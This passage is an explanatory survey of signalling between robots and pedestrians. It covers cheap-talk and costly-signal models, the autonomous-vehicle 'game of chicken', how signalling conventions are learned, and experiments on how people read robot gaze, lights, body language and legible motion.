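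In general, the loss at the best level of noise is *b*(1 − *b*)/3. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that no neutral go-between who hears the sender and then advises the receiver can reduce the loss further. A go-between who only relayed or censored reports would not help, since the sender could do either alone. When the bias is below 1/8, a two-way conversation can achieve the same loss. When the bias is above ½, neither noise, a go-between nor conversation helps.

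| Bias *b* | Most intervals without noise | Person's loss without noise | Person's loss with the best noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Even if people notice every lit lamp, uncertainty about which signals a robot is able to send can have the same effect as missed signals. Blume and Board replace the missed signals with senders who lack the signal. If 7 robots in 52 have no lamp, the responses and the loss of 0.070 are the same as when people miss 7 lit lamps in 52.

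### Why the result is no recipe for design

The figure *b*(1 − *b*)/3 applies to the best equilibrium when the noise level is chosen to suit the bias. The equilibrium in which people ignore the lamps still exists, usually along with a continuum of others, and nothing in the model leads the robot and person to the best one. Blume and colleagues do not know what the best equilibrium looks like for an arbitrary noise level. No amount of noise helps at certain biases, such as 1/8.

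The whole benefit also comes from the robot changing its code. If engineers kept the cutoff at 0.3 and only made the lamp harder to see, people would be worse off.

Other kinds of error can prevent communication. In Blume and Board's *Intentional Vagueness* (2008), the receiver's reading varies randomly around the signal. There are two states, 0 and 1, and the signal can take any value from 0 to 1, like the brightness of a lamp. With a bias of 0.3 and a 10% chance of state 1, communication is possible if the receiver reads the signal exactly, but not if the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Senders also take advantage of these errors. With a bias of ½, a 75% chance of state 1 and a standard deviation of ½, a sender in state 0 sends 0.26, although 0 would identify that state more reliably.

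Reducing the bias helps the person far more than adding noise. Lowering the bias from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the person's loss, whereas ideal noise at a bias of 0.1 cuts it by less than 3%. A binding rule can do better still. Goltsman and colleagues show that the best such rule gives the sender whatever it asks for up to a cap of 1 − *b*. With *b* at 0.1, the person's average loss would be about 0.009. People in a corridor have not agreed to any such rule, but a right-of-way law has a similar effect on a road.

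### Degrees of common interest

A single number can describe bias in a game about width, where acts and states lie along one line. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a measure, *C*, for games without that structure. In games with three states and three acts, they compared how the sender and receiver rank each pair of acts in each state. *C* is in effect the proportion of pairs that both rank the same way, so it is 1 when the rankings always match and 0 when they are always reversed.

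They generated 1,500 games with random payoffs at each level of *C*, and searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depend on the state. The proportion of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with *C*. It stayed below 100% even at *C* = 1, because in about a ninth of those games the same act is best in every state and the receiver has no use for a signal. More surprisingly, a few games had an informative equilibrium at *C* = 0. They constructed a simple example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell:

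| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender shows red in state 1, blue in state 3, and either colour with equal probability in state 2. When the receiver sees red, it chooses act 1. Act 3 would be slightly better in state 1, but it scores nothing in state 2. When the receiver sees blue, all three acts are equally good for it, and it chooses act 2 two thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

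This equilibrium is fragile, since the receiver could choose act 1 every time and do equally well. It also depends on a common interest that *C* does not measure: in state 1, both sides find act 1 nearly as good as their favourite. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez devised a stricter measure that counts this common interest, and still found informative equilibria when that measure was zero. They make no such claim for games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. For a robot's designers, the steady rise with *C* is probably more useful than these exceptions.

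### Cues that are costly to fake

Biologists usually explain honest signals between animals with conflicting interests by their cost, which has to weigh more heavily on a liar. Early braking could work in this way. Suppose a robot has to brake early whenever it asks for the larger share of the corridor, and that this costs it *k*, in the same units as the squared errors. A robot at the cutoff is indifferent when

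(*θ*/2 + *b*)² = (½ − *θ*/2 − *b*)² + *k*, and hence *θ* = ½ − 2*b* + 2*k*.

With *b* at 0.3, a free lamp conveys no information. If *k* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.1 and the person's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.061. If *k* is 0.3, the cutoff is ½ and the loss falls to 0.021, the lowest possible with one lamp when the robot and the person want the same thing. Robots that need a lot of room still brake, because they gain more from getting it.

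The operator, however, loses more from this honesty than they gain. At *k* = 0.1 the robot brakes nine times in ten, which lowers the operator's payoff by 0.09 on average, while better coordination raises it by only 0.02. An operator free to choose would rather have no signal. A cue that lowers the sender's payoff is therefore more likely to survive if honest senders lose almost nothing by giving it. A car that is going to stop has to brake anyway, so it loses little by braking early, while a car that is going to drive on loses time by slowing down.

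*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies senders who can add a visible cost to a free message, which can create new equilibria. A small cost of misreporting may help narrow down multiple equilibria. According to Blume and colleagues, Kartik later found that only the most informative of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria remain as that cost shrinks towards zero, provided that the sender uses higher messages for higher states.

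*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts messages that carry no penalty for lying with an older class of models in which senders can withhold information but not lie. Braking for a pedestrian comes close to the older models, because a car that has not detected the person cannot deliberately brake for them, although it may happen to brake for something else. A light meant to tell the pedestrian "I have seen you" could turn on even if the car had not detected them.

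A car that would stop if someone stepped out has a reason to bluff by holding its speed so that people wait. This bluff has little downside until the car is almost too close to brake. Few cars that are going to drive on would benefit from looking as if they were stopping.

### Where common interest fails for machines

An operator can gain by withholding information, without sending a false signal. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives payoffs that fit the corridor well. Suppose the robot is equally likely to go left or right, and the person can sidestep either way or stand against the wall. A correct sidestep scores 10 for the person but only 2 for the operator, whose robot has to slow down. Standing against the wall scores 8 for the person and 10 for the operator, and a wrong sidestep scores 0 for both. If the lamp shows which way the robot will go, the person sidesteps correctly.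 If it shows the same signal in both cases, a sidestep scores the person only 5 on average, so the person stands against the wall. The operator then gains 8 points and the person loses 2. The original example also has a third state, in which both sides prefer the same act and the sender reveals that state.

Training can create a conflict that nobody intended. Suppose engineers reward a robot's software each time a light pattern makes a person step aside, regardless of where the robot is going. The software will learn to always show the most effective pattern, which will then stop carrying information. If the person can only step aside or carry on, no equilibrium of this game conveys anything that affects their choice. A short trial might still look successful, because people would respond to the pattern's old meaning for a while. Rewarding encounters in which both sides get past quickly would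 make the reward depend on where the robot is going.

A single display may also reach several people from whom the operator wants different things. Suppose two people see the same lamp, and the robot cares equally about how much room each of them leaves. With squared losses, it behaves as if it had one bias, the average of the two. If the biases are 0 and 0.3, the average is 0.15, the cutoff is 0.2, and each person's loss is 0.043. With separate lamps, the loss would be 0.021 for the first person and 0.083 for the second, so sharing a lamp hurts the first and helps the second. Opposite biases can cancel out, so a robot that wants a passer-by to leave 0.3 too much room and a customer waiting for a parcel to leave 0.3 too little has no reason to mislead them with a shared lamp.

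Projections on the ground are public in this way. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to show 18 people the planned paths of small vehicles. Eight felt that the projected paths invaded their space, while six regarded giving way to one another as a courtesy. The sample is too small to reveal much about the general public, but the same projection evidently reached people who disagreed about who should have priority.

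### The crossing game

People can also take advantage of a machine that they know to be cautious. Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analysed this problem as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. His article is *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). The following payoffs, with the car's first, are illustrative and keep the earlier assumption that a collision is 19 times as bad for the person as a needless wait:

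| | Person waits | Person walks |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives on | 1, 0 | −9, −19 |
| Car gives way | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The game has three equilibria. In one, the car drives on and the person waits, and in another, the car gives way and the person walks. In the third, both choose at random, with the car driving on one time in 20 and the person walking one time in ten, so they collide in 0.5% of encounters. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds the same pattern in a version where the car can also slow down without stopping. According to the paper, a car that counts on people waiting does very badly if they walk even occasionally.

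In a summary of his article *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball observes that pedestrians today usually wait even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose than the driver, who may be drunk or distracted. If engineers program a car always to give way, the top row of the table no longer applies. The pedestrian then scores 1 by walking and 0 by waiting, so the best reply is always to walk.

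A yield light then adds nothing, because the person already knows that the car will stop and would walk whether the light was on or off. In Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's terms, the person is a receiver whose best act is the same in every state.

The light regains some value if the car cannot always stop. Millard-Ball's argument depends on sight lines and speeds that leave enough distance for braking. If cars stop in 99% of encounters, a person who needs 95% confidence to walk still walks every time and scores 0.80 on average. A perfectly reliable light would raise this to 0.99 by showing when to wait. If cars stop in 99.9% of encounters, the light adds only 0.019, and if they always stop, it adds nothing. Such a light is therefore most useful when it shows whether the car is physically able to stop.

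Cars could recover their advantage by driving on in slightly more than 5% of encounters, but probably no one would approve such a program. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the alternatives that Millard-Ball considers. Cities might accept that pedestrians have the advantage, or discourage them with fences and fines. In this game, a fine worth more than 1 point would make people wait. People might also keep driving themselves to avoid losing time.

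It is uncertain how closely people's behaviour follows such games. Kalantari and four co-authors (2023) concluded that drivers and pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights do not behave as Nash equilibrium predicts. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a version in which the two sides approach step by step and can signal only by their positions. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a real automated vehicle, in which pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped curve this model predicts.

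Pedestrians can exploit cautious cars only if they can recognise them. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that people may keep waiting while traffic is mixed, because they cannot tell which cars are automated. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models a cyclist with the same uncertainty. If human drivers give way 80% of the time and automated cars always do, someone who needs to be 95% sure that a car will give way waits for every car until three quarters of them are automated. A lamp that identified automated cars would let that person walk in front of them before that point, so an operator has a reason to leave it off.

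## Simulations and laboratory games on how a signalling convention is learned

The models so far describe equilibria but do not explain how a robot and a person would come to share one. Researchers have studied this problem by analysing simple learning rules mathematically, by simulating them, and by having people play Lewis's game for money. Suppose again that the corridor robot has two lamps, that both sides' only goal is to avoid each other, and that the person sees every lamp correctly. This time nobody has chosen a code, and the robot's software and the person both learn from experience.

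### Learning with urns

Under the simplest rule, reinforcement, a player makes each choice in proportion to how often it has succeeded before. One can picture this as drawing balls from urns, a model still in use in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025). The robot has one urn for going left and one for going right, each with a "left lamp" ball and a "right lamp" ball. The person has one urn for each lamp, each with a "keep off the left" ball and a "keep off the right" ball. A meeting has three steps:

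1. The robot draws a ball from the urn for the direction it is about to take, and lights that lamp.
2. The person draws a ball from the urn for that lamp, and keeps off that side.
3. Both put their balls back. If they avoided each other, each also adds another ball of the kind they drew.

Suppose that in the first meeting the robot goes left with its left lamp lit, and the person keeps off the left. In the second meeting, their chance of success is 11/18 if the robot goes left, but only 5/12 if it goes right, because the person has become more likely to respond to a left lamp by keeping off the left. Averaged over the two directions, their chance of success has risen from 0.500 to 0.514.

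Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that such small gains are enough. With two equally likely states, the share of successful meetings approaches 1 with probability 1, and the pair is equally likely to end up with either code. The proof tracks the product of the two success counts that fit the indicator code, minus the product of the two that fit the arrow code. When this difference is zero, the lamps carry no information and learning doesn't tend towards either code. But the random draws keep creating imbalances, and any imbalance tends to grow. Starting with different numbers of balls changes only the odds of ending up with each code. People's experience of car indicators would act like extra balls and presumably make the indicator code more likely.

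### Where learning can stop short

The theorem does not extend to unequal odds. Suppose the robot goes left nine times in ten, and 18 of the first 20 successes came when it went left. If the successes in each direction were split evenly between the two lamps, each of the person's urns now holds ten "keep off the left" balls and two "keep off the right" balls. A robot going right then gets past only one time in six, whichever lamp it lights, so its choice of lamp is rarely reinforced. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, learning sometimes ended with a receiver who ignored the signal and always chose the act that suited the more likely state.

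Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, studied a related process in which strategies that score above average become more common in a population. According to Bruner and colleagues' summary of his results, populations reach a signalling system when two states are equally likely, but some end up pooling when one state is more likely than the other. Huttegger also found that partial communication can evolve.

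With three states, people and robots can get stuck in only some partial pooling equilibria. In the earlier example, the robot never lit the right lamp alone, and people never kept off the right. That equilibrium is easy to escape. Because people never see the right lamp alone, how they would respond to it doesn't affect their payoffs, so some might become disposed to keep off the right if they saw it. A robot going right would then gain by lighting only that lamp.

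Suppose instead that left-going robots light either single lamp, while right-going and waiting robots light both. People keep off the left when they see one lamp, and guess between the other two acts when they see both. They succeed two thirds of the time, as before, but now every signal is in use. If a right-going robot tried the right lamp alone, people would keep off the left. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, worked out which flawed codes can persist. According to her 2006 working paper, two states may share a signal and two signals may share a state, but no signal may go unused while there is a state that receivers never infer. Random drift can still give the population a way out of such a code, for instance if left-going robots happen to stop using the right lamp.

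Argiento and colleagues had left open whether urn learning could end in such a code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that it can, with positive probability, for any larger number of equally likely states. Cochran and Barrett (2020) report in *How signaling conventions are established* that learning failed in about 9% of earlier simulations with three states, 21% with four and 59% with eight.

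### Changing only after repeated failure

A person might instead keep one reading of each lamp until it fails, a rule called win-stay/lose-shift. In its plain form, a player changes after every failure. This can go wrong when both sides use it. Suppose the robot uses the indicator code and the person reads the lamps as arrows. The robot goes left with the left lamp lit, and they block each other. Both then change. The robot now lights the right lamp for both directions, and the person keeps off the left whichever lamp is lit. This works until the robot next goes right, when both change again and their codes are opposite once more. They repeat this cycle indefinitely and succeed in a third of their meetings, less often than if they guessed.

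Cochran and Barrett add inertia, the number of consecutive failures a player accepts before changing. The player counts failures separately for each state or signal. If the robot changes after two failures and the person after one, the pair above shares a code after one failure with each lamp.

Inertia also protects a code once both sides have learned it. Suppose one meeting in ten goes wrong for some unrelated reason, such as a misjudged distance. On average, a person who changes after a single failure abandons a correct reading of a lamp after ten sightings. With an inertia of two, this takes 110 sightings, and with three it takes 1,110.

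### How people learn in the laboratory

Bruner and colleagues ran 20 sessions with 12 students each at the University of California, Irvine. In each session, six students were senders and six were receivers, and a computer paired them at random in each round. The sender saw a symbol such as @ or ! and chose a signal such as # or %, and the receiver then guessed the symbol. The experimenters picked characters with no obvious connection to one another. Players saw only the results of their own pair, and nobody told them how likely each symbol was. Each treatment lasted 60 rounds.

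Cochran and Barrett ran 16 further sessions with almost the same design but varied the number of signals. The table shows how many groups approached a signalling system or, when there were two signals for three states, the best possible score of two thirds.

| States and signals | Bruner and colleagues | Cochran and Barrett |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely states, two signals | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
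| Two states at 70/30, two signals | 7 of 8 | – |
| Two states at 90/10, two signals | 4 of 8 | – |
| Two equally likely states, three signals | – | 6 of 8 |
| Two equally likely states, six signals | – | 5 of 8 |
| Three equally likely states, three signals | 3 of 10 | – |
| Three equally likely states, two signals | – | 3 of 12 |

The order agrees with the theory, but the samples are small. If the odds made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 7 of 8 and 4 of 8 would appear about one time in seven. The gap between 4 of 4 and 3 of 10 is harder to attribute to chance, since one at least that large would appear about one time in 29. The groups at 90/10 also had less practice with the rare state, which each sender saw only about six times in 60 rounds. Rare states on the road could cause the same difficulty.

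Some groups failed in ways that the theory does not describe. One group at 70/30 pooled. Of the four that failed at 90/10, one pooled, two nearly did, and in the fourth the receivers relied on signals that carried so little information that they would have done better to ignore them. None of the three-state groups settled into partial pooling. Their scores were still rising when the experiment ended, so more of them might have found a code with more time.

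People also learned much faster than the urn rule predicts. Most followed a shared code by round 30 in the game with two equally likely states. In Bruner and colleagues' simulations, groups of 12 urn learners took 6,789 rounds on average to reach 95% of the best possible score in this game, and 43,993 with three states. Unequal states were even harder than three states for the simulated learners, but easier for people. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people, as language users, are predisposed to use signals to convey information.

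In Cochran and Barrett's game with two states and two signals, about 90% of players repeated their first successful choice at the next opportunity, while the urn rule predicts that two thirds will. Players also abandoned choices with a long record of success after a few failures in a row, which an urn learner would rarely do. A simulation of win-stay/lose-shift with an inertia of two was more than eight times closer to the groups' average scores than the urn simulation.

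The comparison includes only the groups that succeeded, and some players followed neither rule. Cochran and Barrett acknowledge that an urn rule with larger rewards and some forgetting would fit better than the basic one. But win-stay/lose-shift also explains why people did so badly with three states and two signals. Even the best code fails a third of the time in that game, so players kept abandoning good choices.

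Extra signals slowed people down, whereas simulated urn learners did best with four signals for two states. Receivers often forgot what a rarely used signal meant. Blume's result that spare signals can help communication assumes that the players already know the language. A robot with spare lamps would give newcomers more to learn.

### A robot whose code is fixed

If engineers fix the robot's code, only the person has to learn. Suppose the robot always lights the lamp on the side it will take. A person who learns with urns then has a separate, easy problem for each lamp, because the wrong act never succeeds and so keeps only its one starting ball. After *k* successes with a lamp, they respond to it correctly with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). This probability reaches 95% after 18 successes, which take about 21.5 sightings on average, so two equally common lamps take about 43 meetings.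 With three states, the same calculation gives about 136 meetings. Groups in which everyone was learning took thousands of rounds under the same rule.

A person who uses win-stay/lose-shift with an inertia of two needs at most two failures per lamp to learn what it means. Someone who realises that the lamps must have opposite meanings needs even fewer, as the Austin demonstration suggested.

A fixed code also removes the traps. If the robot goes right only one time in ten, the person needs about 215 meetings to learn the right lamp, but does learn it, because successes with the left lamp no longer affect how they read the right one. Partial pooling disappears for the same reason. Argiento and colleagues point out that in real life a sender may plausibly pick a code and never change it while the receiver adapts. One of Cochran and Barrett's senders said afterwards that this had been her strategy.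 Three of the senders, but none of the receivers, kept their first choices throughout.

The disadvantage of a fixed code is that it cannot adapt to what people already expect. If a person starts with nine balls for the wrong reading of a lamp and one for the right reading, they need about 32 sightings before the correct response is as likely as the wrong one, and about 221 before its probability reaches 95%. A machine that adapts could change its own code instead, but engineers choosing a fixed code have to find out what people expect first.

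### A fleet with two codes

The benefit of a fixed code also depends on every robot having the same one. Suppose a share *q* of the robots use the indicator code, the rest use the arrow code, and people cannot tell the two groups apart. If left and right are equally likely, a robot with its left lamp lit will go left with probability *q*. The best accuracy anyone can achieve is therefore the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. If the fleet is evenly divided, the lamps convey no information about direction, even though each robot is consistent.

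The earlier threshold still applies. If all the robots go left 70% of the time and 70% of them share a code, a person could do just as well by ignoring the lamps and always guessing left. Misreading the lamps lowers accuracy further. A person who correctly sees which lamp is lit in 90% of meetings, and knows that 90% of the robots use the indicator code, predicts the robot's direction correctly only 82% of the time.

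To get the best accuracy, people must also keep using the more common code after it fails, but win-stay/lose-shift makes them switch. The table gives the long-run share of meetings in which people read the robot correctly, assuming that left and right are equally likely and that people always see which lamp is lit.

| Share of robots with the commoner code | Always reads the commoner code | Changes after two failures in a row | Changes after every failure |
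|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This problem arose by accident in one of Cochran and Barrett's groups, where several senders kept using conflicting codes and receivers could not tell who had sent a signal. The group succeeded only 53% of the time over 60 rounds. If passers-by could recognise a robot's maker from its shape or colour, they could learn each maker's code separately, though they would have two codes to remember.

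### Agreeing on a meaning at once

The experiments with abstract symbols deliberately gave people nothing to reason from. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) showed that people can agree on a meaning without any learning period when they have a shared situation to reason about. In its computer game, a sender and a receiver faced three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. Only the sender could see inside. The sender could place white tokens on boxes, and the receiver then chose which boxes to break open with an axe. The pair wanted as many bananas as possible and no scorpions. Twenty-two students completed 64 rounds with changing partners.

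When there was one banana and one token, senders almost always put the token on the banana. Other rounds had two bananas, one scorpion, two axes and still only one token. Marking a banana would identify only one of the two, so senders marked the scorpion in 91% of these rounds. The same token in the same place now meant "avoid this box" instead of "open this box". This was the most common choice for both senders and receivers the first time the situation came up.

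The reversal depended on what both players could see. Shadows on the ground normally showed how many bananas there were. When a wall hid the shadows from the receiver, senders marked the scorpion in only 48% of rounds. When there was only one axe, so the pair could get only one banana anyway, senders marked the scorpion in 32% of rounds.

In a second experiment with 32 other students, players never learned whether they had succeeded. Senders still marked the scorpion in 56% of the critical rounds, but only 45% of the receivers' responses followed that reading. Feedback may therefore help, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. All the players were students at one university and had read the same instructions, so they had more common ground than strangers in a corridor.

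Suppose a robot can project one mark onto a corridor with three lanes, and is about to block one of them. A lone walker needs only one free lane, like a receiver with one axe, and would probably read the mark as "walk here". Two people walking side by side need both free lanes, and might read the same mark as "keep off". These experiments did not test this case, but their results suggest that the same signal can mean different things in different situations, and that people will infer the right meaning less often if they cannot see what limits the robot.

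### Signals that resemble what they mean

People can also interpret a new signal by its resemblance to what it means. In *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, Cheng, Kuo and colleagues asked 13 pairs, each with a teacher and a student, to communicate only by driving cars around a computer screen. The teacher had to convey tasks such as "touch all objects that are small". Students eventually understood 81% of the signs that resembled their meaning, 68% of those that pointed to something on the screen, and only 28% of the arbitrary ones, such as driving in a circle to mean "wrong". Differences in what the signs meant may explain part of the gap, since pairs always conveyed shapes and directions by resemblance, while other ideas are hard to draw with a car.

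Signals can keep this resemblance even after people have practised with them. In *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues had one person draw a chair so that a partner could pick it out from four similar ones. Over eight drawings of the same chair, accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, the time taken fell from 12.2 to 6.8 seconds, and the drawings came to use many fewer strokes. In a repeat with 65 new pairs, people tended to keep the parts that distinguished the chair from the others, such as an unusual backrest.

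Different pairs still simplified the same chair in different ways. Hawkins and colleagues showed the finished drawings to outsiders. Their accuracy improved by 15.8 percentage points over the series when all the drawings came from one pair, but by only 5.6 points when they came from many. An engineer who simplifies a robot's pictograms for a building's regular users may therefore make them harder for visitors to read. Visitors who see a different simplification on every robot will have little chance to learn to read them.

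## Controlled experiments on how people read robots' gaze, lights and posture

The models take reading accuracy as given, but experiments can measure it, and it depends heavily on the channel. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, a broad recent comparison, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) filmed Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in four situations: at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. Each of 210 people watched ten clips of about ten seconds, drawn at random from 78. After each clip they chose what the robot would do next: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, or something else. They also rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

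The robot leaned or moved a limb to one side before a turn, and bowed, crouched or sat to show that it would yield. In other clips it used lights, a short text such as "turning left", or the same words spoken aloud.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | – |
| Speech | 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | above 5.5 |

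People who saw no signal did no better than chance, which is 17% with six possible answers, yet they were fairly confident. Body movement tripled accuracy but slightly lowered confidence. Perhaps people who saw no signal relied on an ordinary expectation, such as that a walking robot will keep walking, while those who saw the robot bow realised that the bow meant something but were unsure what. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy when engineers test a signal.

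Combining matching signals raised confidence, to about 6.1 when both were explicit (lights, text or speech), but did not make predictions more accurate than speech or text alone. Confidence was lower when signals conflicted than when they matched, and the drop was larger when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals contradicted each other. Confidence still did not fall below its level with no signal. Differences in trust were not statistically significant.

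The accuracy figures for text and speech are probably higher than they would be in a real encounter. The display was enlarged in the clips, and the words "turning left" nearly repeat one of the answers. Participants had also seen a diagram introducing the robot's signals, so they knew more about them than a passer-by would. Cohen and colleagues warn that online video may exaggerate the benefit of explicit signals, and that they tested only one robot. Their accuracy figures also do not separate the two kinds of error that matter at a crossing.

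### Gaze and pointing

A second signal is more useful if people misread it in a different way from the first. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, found that people misread gaze and pointing in different ways. Their humanoid robot, NICO, faced 28 people across a touchscreen set into a table. The robot turned its head towards one of seven points that the participants could not see, moved its arm towards the point, or did both. The arm stopped after 60% or 80% of its path. After a beep, participants had two seconds to touch the place where they thought the movement was heading. Each person did 35 trials in each condition.

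People missed the target by 121 millimetres on average when the arm stopped at 60%, and by 85 millimetres when it stopped at 80%. Gaze alone guided people better than the arm at 60%, but worse than the arm at 80%. Gaze and arm together worked better than either cue alone at both lengths. People who saw the arm tended to guess too far to one side, as if they expected the movement to continue past the target, but gaze alone did not produce this error. This difference may be why a second cue helped here but did not help Spot's viewers, who could already get nearly everything from the text.

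People responded fastest to gaze alone, and faster to gaze and arm together than to the arm alone. Response times were measured from the beep, so they do not show how early in the movement people recognised the target. The gaze-only trials always came first and the 80% trials last, so practice may explain some of the improvement between 60% and 80%, but it is unlikely to explain why people were fastest in the gaze-only trials. In another condition, the robot looked slightly to one side of the point it was reaching for. That could show which cue people trust more, but the paper reports no results for it.

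### Legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, contrast legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal early, with predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict because the most expected path to an object may look for some time like the path to the object next to it.

Their model of the observer uses Bayes' rule and assumes that robots move efficiently. For each possible goal, the observer works out how much the robot would have wasted so far if that were where it was going. The probability of a goal *G*, given the path so far, is proportional to

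*P*(*G*) × exp(−[*C* + *V*(now, *G*) − *V*(start, *G*)]).

Here *P*(*G*) is the probability of goal *G* before the robot moves, *C* is the cost of the path so far, and *V* is the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from a given position. The expression in square brackets is the waste.

Suppose a robot is heading for one of two equally likely doors. Both are 4 metres ahead, with one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. Let each metre of travel cost 10 units. The table shows what this observer would believe after the robot's first metre.

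| Direction of the first metre | Waste if the goal is the right door | Waste if the goal is the left door | Belief in the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right door (14° to the right) | 0 m | 0.15 m | 0.82 |
| 30° to the right | 0.05 m | 0.35 m | 0.95 |
| 60° to the right | 0.38 m | 0.84 m | 0.99 |

A detour of 5 centimetres raises the observer's belief in the true goal from 0.82 to 0.95. Dragan and colleagues score a whole path by averaging this belief over the movement, giving more weight to earlier moments. A motion planner can then adjust the path to raise the score.

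The last row shows a weakness of the model. Its observer considers only two doors, so exaggeration always strengthens the belief in one of them. A real person who saw the robot set off at 60° might think it was broken or going somewhere else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path may depart from what people expect. In its tests with newcomers, exaggeration within this limit made the goal easier to recognise. Exaggeration beyond the limit confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew the goal.

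A legible path doesn't need an agreed code, as a lamp does, because people can infer the robot's goal from how much extra distance the path would add for each destination. In the example, setting off at 30° to the right wastes seven times as much distance if the robot wants the left door as it does if the robot wants the right one. The difference is only 30 centimetres, so an operator with something to gain could easily use the robot's path to mislead people. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deceptive movement.

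Cohen and colleagues did not optimise Spot's movements for legibility, so their 44% figure is weak evidence of how well people would read a path that was optimised for it.

### How people weigh an unreliable gaze

According to the models, people should ignore a cue when it is less reliable than what they already know. *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot. Participants sat opposite the robot and put blue or yellow cubes into one of two containers. A screen showed a two-coloured bar beside each container, and each cube belonged in the container whose bar had more of its colour. The bars differed by 5 or 8 percentage points on easy trials and by 1 or 4 on hard ones.

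Before the participant could move, the robot turned its head and eyes towards one container. For 24 people it looked at the correct one 80% of the time, and for another 25 it did so only half the time. A correct choice earned two points and a mistake lost two. Over 120 trials, the error rates were as follows:

| Trials and robot | Errors when the gaze was right | Errors when the gaze was wrong |
|---|---|---|
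| Hard, 80% reliable | 16% | 31% |
| Hard, 50% reliable | 20% | 22% |
| Easy, 80% reliable | 3% | 4% |
| Easy, 50% reliable | 4% | 5% |

On easy trials, people could judge the bars correctly about 96% of the time. Both robots were less accurate than that, and people ignored them. The attention threshold predicts this if the accuracy of a person's own eyesight replaces the background odds. On hard trials, the gaze influenced only people who had the reliable robot. When that robot was wrong, they made more errors than people who had learned to ignore their robot.

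The net benefit was small. Weighting the two error rates by how often the robot was right gives an overall error rate of 19% with the reliable robot, against 21% with the random one. People could have gained more. Suppose someone's impression of the bars is normally distributed across trials and is correct 79% of the time on its own. If they also knew that the gaze was right 80% of the time and combined the two perfectly, their error rate would fall to about 14%, with errors in 5% of trials when the robot was right and 52% when it was wrong.

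By the same calculation, people who had the reliable robot behaved as if it were right about 59% of the time. Those who had the random robot behaved as if it were right 51% of the time, which is almost exactly correct. So people judged the useless cue accurately but gave the useful one too little weight, as the blue jays did when they sometimes ignored a helpful signal. The 59% is a group average, so it could come from a mixture of people who followed the robot closely and people who ignored it. Participants also had to learn how reliable the robot was as they went along.

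A second experiment tested whether people's expectations about an action affect how they respond to gaze. Thirty-nine people stood facing iCub with two bottles between them, one representing juice and the other fabric softener. A recorded voice mentioned something to drink, the laundry or the weather, and the robot looked at one of the bottles. A letter then appeared briefly under one bottle or the other, and participants had to identify the letter.

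When the robot had looked at the bottle that matched the request, people were 41 milliseconds faster if the letter appeared under that bottle than if it appeared under the other one. After a remark about the weather, they were 22 milliseconds faster under the bottle the robot had looked at. When the robot had looked at the wrong bottle, people were 15 milliseconds slower if the letter appeared there, which Perez-Osorio and colleagues treat as no reliable effect.

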